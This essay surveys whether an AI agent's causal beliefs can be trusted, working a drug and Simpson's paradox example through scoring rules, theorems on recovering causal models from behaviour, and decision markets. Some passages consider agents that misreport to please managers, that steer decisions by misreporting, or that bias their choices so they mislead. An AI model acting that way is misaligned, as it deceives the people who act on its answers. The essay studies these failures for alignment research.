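# Can an AI Agent's Reported Causal Beliefs Be Trusted? Incentives, Learning and the Cost of Thinking

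## What would it mean to trust an agent's answer to a causal question?

A causal query is a question about what would happen if someone acted to set a variable to a particular value. For example, how many patients would recover if doctors gave all of them a drug, or how would a shop's sales change if it cut its prices? People will want to put such questions to AI agents, which are programs that choose actions to pursue an objective, because an agent can take in far more records than a person can read. The principal is the person or organization that asks the question, acts on the answer and sets the agent's reward. Whether the principal should trust the answer depends on how well the agent understands cause and effect and on whether its answer reflects that understanding.

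Statisticians worked on the first of these long before anyone asked a machine about it. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes its subject as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and notes that it requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. Much of the difficulty comes from needing these extra assumptions.

### Seeing and doing

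The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions onto a ladder with three rungs, which *Causal Inference in Educational Systems* (2021) sets out in a table. Questions on the lowest rung are about association, meaning how likely outcome $Y$ is among cases where we see $X$. This is the observational conditional, written $P(Y \mid X)$. Questions on the middle rung are about intervention, meaning how likely $Y$ is if we make $X$ happen, which Pearl writes as $P(Y \mid do(X))$. Questions on the top rung are counterfactual. They are about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different, such as whether a patient who died without taking a drug would have lived if they had taken it. Choosing between actions usually requires answering an intervention question.

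Answering a causal question requires a causal model, which "predicts the effects of interventions" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*). *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives a standard construction. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model and are the source of randomness. Every other variable has a structural equation, a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever changing the first can change the second. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

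Take an invented illness as an example. Half the patients have a severe case ($S=1$) and half a mild one ($S=0$). Doctors give a drug ($T=1$) to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. With the drug, 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe patients recover ($Y=1$). Without it, 45% of mild patients and 5% of severe patients do. So severity depends on chance alone, treatment depends on severity and chance, and recovery depends on severity, treatment and chance. In the graph, arrows run from $S$ to $T$, from $S$ to $Y$ and from $T$ to $Y$. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. For 2,000 patients, the hospital's records would on average look like this:

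| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Mild | 100 | 80 (80%) | 900 | 405 (45%) |
| All | 1,000 | 260 (26%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) |

The drug helps both severe and mild patients, yet in the bottom row the untreated patients do much better. This is Simpson's paradox, and it occurs here because doctors gave the drug mostly to people who were likely to do badly anyway.

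Now intervene. If the hospital treats everyone, the equation linking treatment to severity disappears, and the treated group is half severe and half mild, like the patients as a whole:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(T=1)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(T=0)) = 0.5 \times 0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.25$$

The observational conditionals use the same four recovery rates with different weights, because 90% of the patients whom doctors treated were severe and 90% of those they left untreated were mild:

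$$P(Y=1 \mid T=1) = 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid T=0) = 0.9 \times 0.45 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.41$$

Treatment doubles the recovery rate, and anyone who reads the raw frequencies as effects will withhold it.

The first pair of equations weights each group by its share of all patients, which is an instance of back-door adjustment. *Formalizing Statistical Causality via Modal Logic* (2022) applies it to a similar drug example in which gender is the confounder, with 80% of the women and 20% of the men taking the drug. The arithmetic is easy, but the table above doesn't show whether it is the right arithmetic. Suppose nurses recorded "severe" two days after the decision to treat, and the drug itself made patients severe. Every number in the table could stay the same, but the arrow between $S$ and $T$ would point the other way, there would be no confounder, and the correct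 value of $P(Y=1 \mid do(T=1))$ would be 0.26. An agent with perfect records will therefore still get the answer wrong if it has the wrong graph. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) uses Simpson's paradox to show that raw data don't yield causal conclusions without further assumptions, and Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that all causal claims are conditional on such assumptions.

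### Honest answers and truthful answers

The environment has a true causal model, and the agent has a subjective model, which represents what it believes. The agent's report may match either, both or neither. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to define truthful and honest answers. An answer about a variable is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that the agent's subjective model makes most probable, given what the agent observes.

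They illustrate this with a football referee who must call offside and whose only information is what his linesmen tell him. One referee follows linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and on one occasion his call is wrong. He was honest but his call was not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee overrules linesmen who are always right because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes. He is honest too, but his error comes from his model of how the reports come about, and more information of the same kind wouldn't help him.

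These definitions fit questions whose answer is a single value. Friedl and colleagues point out that one can also read a question as a request for the agent's credence, or degree of belief, and that the definition of honesty then has to change. Treatment decisions need that reading. If the principal asks only for a best guess on whether an untreated patient will recover, an agent with credence 0.25 and an agent with credence 0.41 both answer "no", so their answers don't show the difference that matters. A report on a causal query is therefore honest if it equals the probability that the subjective model gives after the intervention, and truthful if it equals the probability that the true model gives.

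In the drug example, the true answer for treating everyone is 0.50. An agent that reports 0.26 because it thinks the drug makes the illness severe is honest but wrong. A second agent also believes 0.26 but reports 0.50 because the hospital's managers like the drug. Its report is dishonest, even though it happens to be correct. A principal who could check reports only against the results of a clinical trial would prefer the second agent, which might then mislead them on the next question by again reporting what the managers like.

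Halpern and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities over many possible causal models, and the agent revises these probabilities as it sees the effects of its interventions. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.7 to the confounded graph and 0.3 to the one in which the drug causes severity. Its honest report for treating is then $0.7 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.26 = 0.428$, and for not treating $0.7 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.41 = 0.298$. Neither number is correct, but their ranking is, and it stays correct as long as the agent gives the confounded graph a probability above 0.375. An honest agent with somewhat mistaken beliefs may therefore be good enough for a principal who only needs to choose whether to treat.

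### Paying for honest forecasts

One can try to give the agent an incentive to be honest. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to its forecast and what then happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a rule as proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the correct one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. The forecaster works out expected scores from its own beliefs, so under a strictly proper rule it expects to score highest by reporting what it believes.

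Suppose a trial has already assigned a patient to treatment, so that nothing the agent reports can affect the outcome. Let $p$ be the agent's belief that the patient will recover and $f$ the probability it reports. The Brier score is $-(f-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

$$-\left[p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2\right] = -(f-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

The agent controls only the first term, which reaches its maximum of zero when $f=p$. An agent that believes 0.50 but reports 0.70 expects a score of −0.29, compared with −0.25 if it reports 0.50. The logarithmic score is $\ln f$ if the patient recovers and $\ln(1-f)$ if not. Its expected value is highest where the derivative, $p/f - (1-p)/(1-f)$, is zero, which is again at $f=p$. For the agent that believes 0.50, reporting 0.70 lowers the expected log score from about −0.69 to −0.78.

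The second term in the Brier formula, $-p(1-p)$, is an honest forecaster's expected score, and it depends on how predictable the outcome is. It is lowest at $p=0.5$ and rises to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. An honest agent therefore expects −0.25 on a treated patient and about −0.19 on an untreated one. Under the log score, the corresponding values are −0.69 and −0.56. The agent expects a higher score from forecasting for untreated patients, even though they do worse, because their failure to recover is easier to predict than the outcome for treated patients, who have an even chance of recovery.

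This is harmless as long as the report changes nothing, because the agent can't choose which patient it gets. Boeken and colleagues note that most work on scoring rules assumes that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event, and that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. The assumption fails when the principal uses the report to decide on treatment. The agent may then gain by steering, which means misreporting to change the action the principal takes.

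### What reward means for a trained model

All of this assumes that the agent wants the payment. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this assumption badly fits a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. One can tell an LLM that it will earn money according to its Brier score, but it can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

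Reward is used earlier, during training. In the first phase, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, developers show the model the start of a passage and slightly adjust its parameters to make the actual next word more probable. In a later phase, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people (or a second model trained to predict their ratings) rate them. Developers then adjust the model further to make highly rated answers more likely. Reward is a number that guides these later adjustments. When people say that misreporting "pays" a trained model, they mean that training with this reward tends to produce a model that misreports.

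Friedl and colleagues point out that a payment scheme takes an agent's goals as fixed and arranges the situation so that honesty serves them, whereas training shapes the goals themselves, if the model has any. The honesty also has to last when nobody is scoring the answers, which is normal for a language model in use. A strictly proper scoring rule guarantees only that honest reports score best on the questions developers score. That guarantee doesn't cover what the model does on other questions, and Friedl and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem about that behavior.

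### Do language models have beliefs to report?

If a language model has no beliefs, the word "honest", as defined above, doesn't apply to it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs, partly because they disagree about what a belief is.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, urges caution in applying the word "belief" to language models. He had written earlier that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. He now explains that this was a remark about how to use the word "know", not a metaphysical claim. He argues that "belief" ordinarily applies to creatures that can check their beliefs against the world. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and change their mind, but a simple chatbot can't. As developers add cameras, tools and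 the ability to act, the word needs fewer caveats. On this view, an agent that runs experiments has a better claim to causal beliefs than a chatbot that has only learned from text.

Herrmann and Levinstein think the argument from sequence prediction confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A language model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. They consider it an open question whether a given model does this, and would settle it by looking inside the model for a representation that is accurate, coherent, uniform across domains, and used to produce the model's output.

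Interpretationists can attribute beliefs to a system without examining its internal workings. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) states their view roughly as follows: a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents have beliefs according to every viable theory of this kind, and according to the related theories that define belief by dispositions to behave. It also raises the worry that, on some versions, a thermometer would have beliefs too.

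This version of the question can at least be tested by experiment. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision, and checked whether a single inferred number, read as a degree of belief, predicted the answers. It predicted them well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical dispute open, and a sceptic can accept all their results. It is also unclear whose belief it would be. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the beliefs that models state in separate conversations frequently violate the rules of probability, while stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue. Beliefs might therefore be better attributed to a model in a particular conversation than to the model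 as such.

A principal deciding whether to treat seems to need only the modest reading, in which the agent's subjective model is whichever causal model best predicts what the agent does. If no single model predicts both its answers and its choices, there is no fact about whether a report was honest. If someone can run the trial, the principal can still check whether the report was truthful, meaning that it matched the treatment's actual effect.

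### What a trustworthy answer requires

Suppose the hospital asks its agent how many patients would recover if doctors treated everyone. The answer deserves trust only if many conditions hold.

1. The agent needs a causal model that covers the question. If it has never learned that severity drives treatment, the best it can offer is likely to be 0.26.
2. The principal has to score the causal question. If the score comes from whichever patients doctors happened to treat, 0.26 is the report that scores best, and an agent that knows better loses by reporting 0.50.
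3. Honesty has to pay even though the report decides who gets the drug.
4. The agent's experience must include the relevant action. An agent that wrongly thinks the drug useless, and whose advice keeps doctors from using it, may never see the results that would correct it.
5. Working the answer out must be worth the effort. Otherwise the agent does better with a default answer, the best report it can give without the computation.

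A failure on one of these can cause or hide a failure on another. For example, an agent that steers doctors away from the drug also prevents new evidence about it from being gathered.

A language model also has to work out its answer from the hospital's own case, since a remembered answer to a similar textbook problem may be wrong there. It has to be honest even when nobody can check its answer. And when it makes the decision itself, it should act on the probabilities it reports. A model that reports 0.50 for treatment and 0.25 for no treatment, for example, should not withhold the drug from patients it is supposed to cure.

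## Does a capable agent have a causal model to report?

An agent can't report causal beliefs it doesn't have. One way to check for them is to watch its choices. If an agent keeps choosing well after someone changes how its environment works, its choices must somehow depend on what causes what. Several theorems make this precise. Each assumes that the agent chooses well, or at least consistently, and shows how an outsider could work out a causal model from its choices.

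### Choices under many changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. This model is a causal graph together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. In their setup, the agent makes a single decision, and a utility function scores each combination of decision and circumstances.

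The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so it doesn't apply to an agent that treats patients. Suppose instead that doctors still decide who gets the drug, and the agent only decides whether to book a place at a rehabilitation clinic, without seeing the patient. Booking gains 9 points if the patient recovers and loses 1 point if not, and not booking scores 0. Booking doesn't affect recovery.

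The changes are interventions on the environment. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as "give everyone the drug" or "swap treated and untreated". They also allow mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. The agent learns which change has happened but gets no practice under it. Richens and Everitt also assume that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, since an agent that should always book could succeed without knowing how it behaves. Finally, they assume that whoever infers the model already knows the agent's utility function and the list of variables.

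Now suppose an investigator wants to find $p = P(Y=1 \mid do(T=1))$ from the agent's bookings. If everyone gets the drug, booking gains $9p - (1-p) = 10p - 1$ on average, so a booking shows only that $p$ is above 0.1. To learn more, the investigator mixes in a second intervention with a known result. With probability $q$ everyone gets the drug, and with probability $1-q$ something makes recovery impossible, in which case booking loses 1 point. The expected gain from booking is then

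$$q(10p-1) - (1-q) = 10pq - 1.$$

An optimal agent books when $q$ is above $1/(10p)$ and doesn't when $q$ is below it. The investigator varies $q$, finds the point where the agent switches, and solves for $p$. An agent that acts on the hospital's true model, where $p = 0.50$, switches at $q = 0.20$. One that thinks the drug makes patients severe has $p = 0.26$ and switches at about 0.38.

The investigator finds the rest of the model in the same way, working backwards from the utility. The investigator first sets both severity and treatment, and finds the four recovery rates. (Severe untreated patients recover so rarely that the agent won't book at all, so there the investigator mixes in guaranteed recovery instead.) Next, the investigator sets only treatment. Treated patients recover in 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, so an overall rate of 0.50 means that half the patients are severe.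 The same calculation for untreated patients also gives half. Treatment therefore doesn't change severity, and the graph has no arrow from $T$ to $S$. Finally, the investigator sets only severity and finds that severe patients get the drug 90% of the time and mild ones 10%, so there is an arrow from $S$ to $T$. The agent's yes-or-no bookings have now revealed the whole graph and its probabilities, including facts about severity, which the agent never observed.

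Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks that meet their assumptions, the optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that directly or indirectly affect the utility. The exceptions involve coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average, and so never affects which decision is best.

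Real agents make mistakes, and regret is the expected utility they lose by choosing less than optimally. If regret never exceeds a small bound $\delta$, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows. In the booking task, an agent with $p = 0.50$ and regret of at most 0.1 could switch anywhere from $q = 0.18$ to $q = 0.22$, so the investigator's estimate of $p$ would fall between about 0.45 and 0.56. Once the bound exceeds about 0.32, the same switching point could come from an agent that believes 0.50 or one that believes 0.26, so this test can no longer distinguish the two graphs.

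Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret under any such change. But these results don't guarantee that training gives an agent a causal model. The hospital's records fit two different graphs, so an agent that has learned only from those records may choose badly when the hospital starts treating everyone, unless some built-in assumption happens to lead it to the correct graph. Richens and Everitt conclude that, in machine learning generally, training can't reliably produce an agent that copes with all these changes if the training data don't determine the causal model.

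### When the agent's own actions matter

Most agents that people would want to consult affect their environment. If the agent chooses the treatment and wants patients to recover, its choice depends on the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. A single point at which the agent switches its choice could reveal that the drug adds 0.25 to the recovery rate, but the two rates could still be 0.50 and 0.25 or 0.90 and 0.65.

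Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that robust agents must also have learned the causal model under mediation, where an agent's action affects its utility through the environment, as when a factory robot moves tools and transforms products. Their algorithm for recovering the model queries an optimal policy oracle, which returns the best policy for any change the investigator names. Investigators can also supply causal knowledge they already have, for example that doctors recorded severity before deciding on treatment. Ceriscioli and Mohan identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. They also apply the results to tasks in which an agent acts repeatedly while seeing only part of the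 environment's state.

Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, treats learning a causal model from an agent as a new form of causal discovery, which usually relies on observations or experiments. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) works in the opposite direction, from a causal model to good decisions, for an agent that doesn't know which change has occurred. The agent keeps a joint belief about the current state and the change, and standard planning methods still apply.

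### Choices between goals

An agent may also show its competence by pursuing many different goals in a fixed environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that sees the state of its environment and picks an action, after which the next state follows with a probability that depends only on that state and action. The investigator wants to recover these transition probabilities. There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. A goal is a sequence of outcomes to bring about, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

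Suppose 80% of mild patients recover when the agent gives them the drug. The investigator offers the agent two ways to succeed. It can press a red button, treat the next 100 mild patients and have at most $k$ of them recover, or it can press a blue button, treat the next 100 and have more than $k$ recover. Pressing a button commits the agent to that outcome, and it can't control how many patients then recover, so it can only pick the likelier outcome. The investigator raises $k$ step by step from 0. An optimal agent presses blue at first and switches to red when $k$ reaches the median number of recoveries, which is 80. The estimated recovery rate is therefore $80/100 = 0.80$.

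An imperfect agent can switch at the wrong place, but only within limits. Let $X$ be the number of recoveries among $N$ patients and $k^*$ the switching point. Competence implies that $P(X \le k^*)$ and $P(X \ge k^*)$ are both at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, then keeps $k^*$ within $\sqrt{Np(1-p)/(1-\delta)}$ of $Np$. Dividing by $N$ gives the error in the estimate $\hat p$, and since $N$ trials make a goal of depth $n = 2N+1$, the bound is

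$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With 100 patients and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is off by at most 0.042. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate ($\delta = 0.9$), the error is at most 0.13 with 100 patients and 0.013 with 10,000. So an agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it meets this low standard on very long goals.

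Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behavior, giving some agents longer records than others. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. The result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and the investigators could pose any goal they liked.

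The result depends on the long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve in the next step, its choices place no limits on any single transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, which it can know without knowing how good any action is. A hospital agent that only picks the better treatment for the next patient might therefore be able to rank the treatments but have no probabilities to report.

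Even the full set of transition probabilities leaves some causal questions unanswered. Suppose each state includes a patient's fever and inflammation, recorded at the same moment. The transition probabilities are the same whether inflammation causes fever or fever causes inflammation, so an agent can be optimal at every goal without knowing which causes the other. It knows how its own actions affect both, but it may not know what would happen if someone found a new way to lower the fever directly. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

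### Preferences that reveal a subjective model

These theorems recover the true model, at least approximately, because they assume that the agent does well in the real environment. To judge whether a report is honest, the principal needs the agent's subjective model, which may be wrong. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows how to recover that model from the agent's preferences between interventions.

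Their agent ranks actions, including simple ones such as "give the drug" and conditional ones such as "if the case is severe, give the drug, otherwise do nothing". If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, it can be represented by a causal model, a probability distribution over the circumstances that the model takes as given, and a utility function over outcomes. Under this representation, the agent prefers one action to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Nobody needs to know the agent's utility function beforehand, because it can be derived from the ranking along with the agent's beliefs.

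One axiom, called cancellation, requires consistent preferences across conditional actions. For example, an agent that would rather treat only severe patients than treat everyone must also like treating nobody at least as much as treating only mild patients, because the options in each comparison differ only in whether mild patients get the drug.

An agent's indifference between two actions can reveal its causal beliefs. If an agent cares about recovery and, with all the circumstances of a case fixed, is indifferent between "give the drug" and "give the drug and also make the patient recover", it must think the drug alone would produce recovery in that case. An agent that didn't care about recovery would be indifferent whatever it believed, so the method depends on outcomes that matter to the agent. Halpern and Piermont also characterize when the agent's ranking of such actions fits only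 one causal model. Halpern and colleagues treat this theorem as the foundation for their account of how agents revise causal beliefs. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, gives axioms under which preferences determine a unique causal graph, but not the equations that describe how each variable responds to its causes.

This result requires the investigator to know how the agent ranks all the actions, including ones like "make the patient recover" that nobody can carry out, whereas ordinary behavior shows only which available action came first. Richens and colleagues add that most current AI systems violate the strong rationality assumptions behind theorems of this kind. They offer an intermediate result, in which the agent comes close to optimal according to its own model, right or wrong, and their goal-switching procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. An agent that wrongly thinks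 the drug cures 60% of mild patients would switch near 60, and its honest report would be about 0.60.

### How much behavior leaves open

These results require an agent that performs well or consistently across a very wide range of situations. Richens and Everitt assume low regret under local interventions on every relevant variable, and no real agent has a record like that. They expect that competence under fewer changes still requires some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. Checking that the agent's regret is low when everyone gets the drug also requires knowing how patients fare in that case, which is what the principal wanted to ask. So although the theorem shows what a robust agent must know, it doesn't give a principal who can't run the trial a way to find out whether the agent is robust.

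An investigator can also mistake an unusual goal for a false belief. Suppose the booking agent correctly believes that $p = 0.50$, but loses 2 points for each unused place rather than the 1 the investigator assumes. It then switches at about $q = 0.36$ instead of 0.20. The investigator, still using the old scores, infers that the agent believes $p \approx 0.28$ and may conclude that it has the wrong graph. This matters for trained systems because developers know what they rewarded but not necessarily what the system ended up pursuing.

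Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much remains uncertain about an agent whose goal is known and who is fully competent, but only in one environment. They call an agent grounded if it has correct beliefs about the effects of each of its decisions in that environment. They then ask what the agent would choose if someone intervened on a variable other than its decision.

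In their example, an agent chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The agent knows how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. Now suppose the hospital wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that keeps blood pressure at the healthy level. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that agree on everything anyone could have observed so far and disagree about these new patients. Working through their equations gives these rates of good outcomes:

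| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and one with the second would choose A. Both treat the usual patients identically, so observing those treatments cannot show which model an agent has.

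Bellot and colleagues also work out exactly when past behavior lets an observer rule out a choice. In the simplest case, the agent sees nothing about the patient before deciding. Some of the usual patients already have healthy blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them and their success rates stay the same. For everyone else, the agent could believe that a treatment always fails, always succeeds or anything in between. An observer can therefore rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. In the example, 40% of the usual patients have healthy blood pressure. All of these do well on B and half do well on A. B's worst case is therefore 0.40, while A's best case is $0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80$, so the observer can't rule out A. With the same success rates, more than two thirds of the usual patients would need healthy blood pressure before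 the observer could be sure that the agent will choose B.

This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and Everitt, which assumes an investigator who sees the agent's choices under every change, including ones that fix blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give the investigator only one environment, which is closer to what a principal usually has. They also show that behavior alone can't reveal whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

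Two papers from 2026 try to show that competence implies a model under broader conditions. The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) considers agents that see only part of it, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) seeks related theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty. Weaker conditions would make these results apply to more agents, but they wouldn't remove the ambiguity that Bellot and colleagues found, which comes from seeing too few situations.

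### Having a model and being able to report it

An agent may answer causal questions badly even if it passes every test and its choices determine a correct causal model. Richens and Everitt show that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that an investigator who could query the policy under enough different changes could calculate the model from the results. The proof does not require the agent to do this calculation, or to have any internal component that holds the number 0.50. Richens and colleagues likewise say that their own theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent "knows".

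Imagine a hospital agent built from two parts. One makes the bookings and has become excellent at it through practice in many hospitals. The other answers questions in English and has learned from this hospital's records. The booking part switches at $q = 0.20$, which implies a recovery rate of 0.50. But the answering part gives 26% when asked how many patients would recover if everyone got the drug. The theorems in this section don't rule this out, because they cover only certain choices, and the answer isn't one of them. It would be odd to call the agent a liar, since the part that answered had no access to the better estimate. A single neural network might be divided in the same way, with the computations that guide its actions separate from those that produce its explanations. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models' answers agree with their actions.

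Conversely, an agent might have an accurate causal model but plan badly with it. Its choices would then show high regret, and the procedure of Richens and colleagues could miss knowledge that the agent could have stated if asked. They suggest that looking inside the network may reveal this knowledge. Researchers can train a second, simpler program called a probe to read facts about the environment from the network's internal activity, then alter that activity and see whether the behavior changes to match. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello that represented the state of the board. When researchers changed this representation, the network's predictions changed accordingly, even for positions outside its training data. But a representation of the current board does not amount to a model of what actions cause. And because researchers train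 the probe too, it can be unclear whether a model found this way belongs to the network or to the probe.

Instead of asking the agent, a principal could offer it choices and infer 0.50 from where it switches. But even a small environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, each requiring its own series of choices, and Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work. The approach also assumes that the agent chooses only to achieve the goal it was given. If the agent knows that the principal will use its choices to decide who gets the drug, and cares about that decision, it can deliberately switch at 0.38, misreporting through its choices just as it could in words.

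## Does a conditional forecast answer a causal question?

An agent can have the right causal model, report honestly and still mislead the principal if the principal rewards it for answering a different question. Suppose the hospital scores its agent on ordinary patients, whose doctors decide whether to treat them. The agent states one probability of recovery for treated patients and another for untreated ones, and the hospital computes its Brier score from the outcomes. Of the patients whom doctors treat, 26% recover. Reporting 0.26 for them scores about −0.19 on average, while reporting 0.50, the recovery rate if doctors treated everyone, scores −0.25. For untreated patients, reporting 0.41, the rate at which they recover, scores −0.24, while reporting 0.25, the rate if doctors treated no one, scores −0.27. The agent therefore does best by reporting 0.26 and 0.41. Both forecasts are accurate,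 but a hospital that reads them as the effects of treating and not treating will stop using the drug.

Now suppose the hospital flips a coin to decide who gets the drug. Half the treated patients are then severe cases, and the best reports become 0.50 and 0.25. The best reports changed only because the hospital changed how it chooses whom to treat, since the agent and the scoring rule are the same.

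### Markets in conditional forecasts

Most of the debate about this gap concerns decision markets, where traders bet on what will follow from a decision and the decision-maker compares the prices. The economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea in April 1996, according to *My Best Idea* (2026). He calls its use in government "futarchy".

In the hospital's case, one contract would pay $1 if a patient recovers, with a refund if doctors don't give the patient the drug. A second contract would pay $1 if the patient recovers, with a refund if doctors do give the drug. A trader who knows the hospital's records but hasn't seen the patient will pay up to 26 cents for the first contract and 41 cents for the second, even if she knows that the drug works. If she paid 50 cents for the first, she would lose 24 cents on average whenever doctors gave the drug.

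In his lecture slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias, which arises when traders think the decision-makers will use information the traders lack. His example is a company that may replace its chief executive (CEO). In a simple version, traders think the company is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it is weak, its shares will be worth $50 under a new CEO and $30 under the old one. If it is strong, they will be worth $70 under a new CEO and $80 under the old one. The average is $60 with a new CEO and $55 with the old one, so on the traders' information the company should replace him. But the board knows the company's condition and will replace him only if it is weak. The share price is therefore $50 conditional on replacing him and $80 conditional on keeping him, so anyone who reads these prices as the effects of each choice will want to keep him.

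In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson says he designed his own version as a worst case. He varies the correlation between the two share values and concludes that the prices seldom favor the wrong option. But we can learn little from this about how often decision makers have private information. Doctors nearly always do, because they examine their patients.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, thinks the problem is much more serious. One real market, played for points, gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and other prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. The no-fly zone might itself have raised the risk. But declaring one would also have shown that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might have taken other dangerous steps. If people bet on an outcome that comes well after the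 decision, the outcome can't have caused the decision, but something else could still have caused both. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same criticism in 2015, using a presidential election as its example.

People still use market prices to estimate causal effects. *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) estimates that a candidate named Platner was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning an election by about 10 percentage points. The estimate is based on how the price of a Democratic win moved with the price of his dropping out. The article notes that this assumes the news that moved these prices affected the party's chances only by changing his chance of dropping out.

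### When the two quantities coincide

Boeken and colleagues work out when a forecast that influences decisions can be correct. Suppose a principal acts on a forecast $F$, and the action $A$ affects an outcome $Y$, so the causal graph has arrows from $F$ to $A$ and from $A$ to $Y$. An ordinary forecast of $Y$ can then make itself wrong. In their example, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid wave is above one half, and distancing always prevents the wave. The wave therefore comes only if the forecast probability is one half or less, so every forecast is wrong. But the forecaster can instead predict a wave without distancing and no wave with it, and these conditional forecasts are both correct whatever the policymakers do.

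Boeken and colleagues call the target forecast-invariant if

$$P(Y \mid A, do(F)) = P(Y \mid A),$$

which means that, once we know the action, changing the forecast makes no difference to how likely each outcome is. Their first theorem takes a causal graph and considers every model that fits it. All these models have a correct conditional forecast exactly when the target is forecast-invariant in all of them, and this happens exactly when $A$ d-separates $F$ from $Y$ in the graph.

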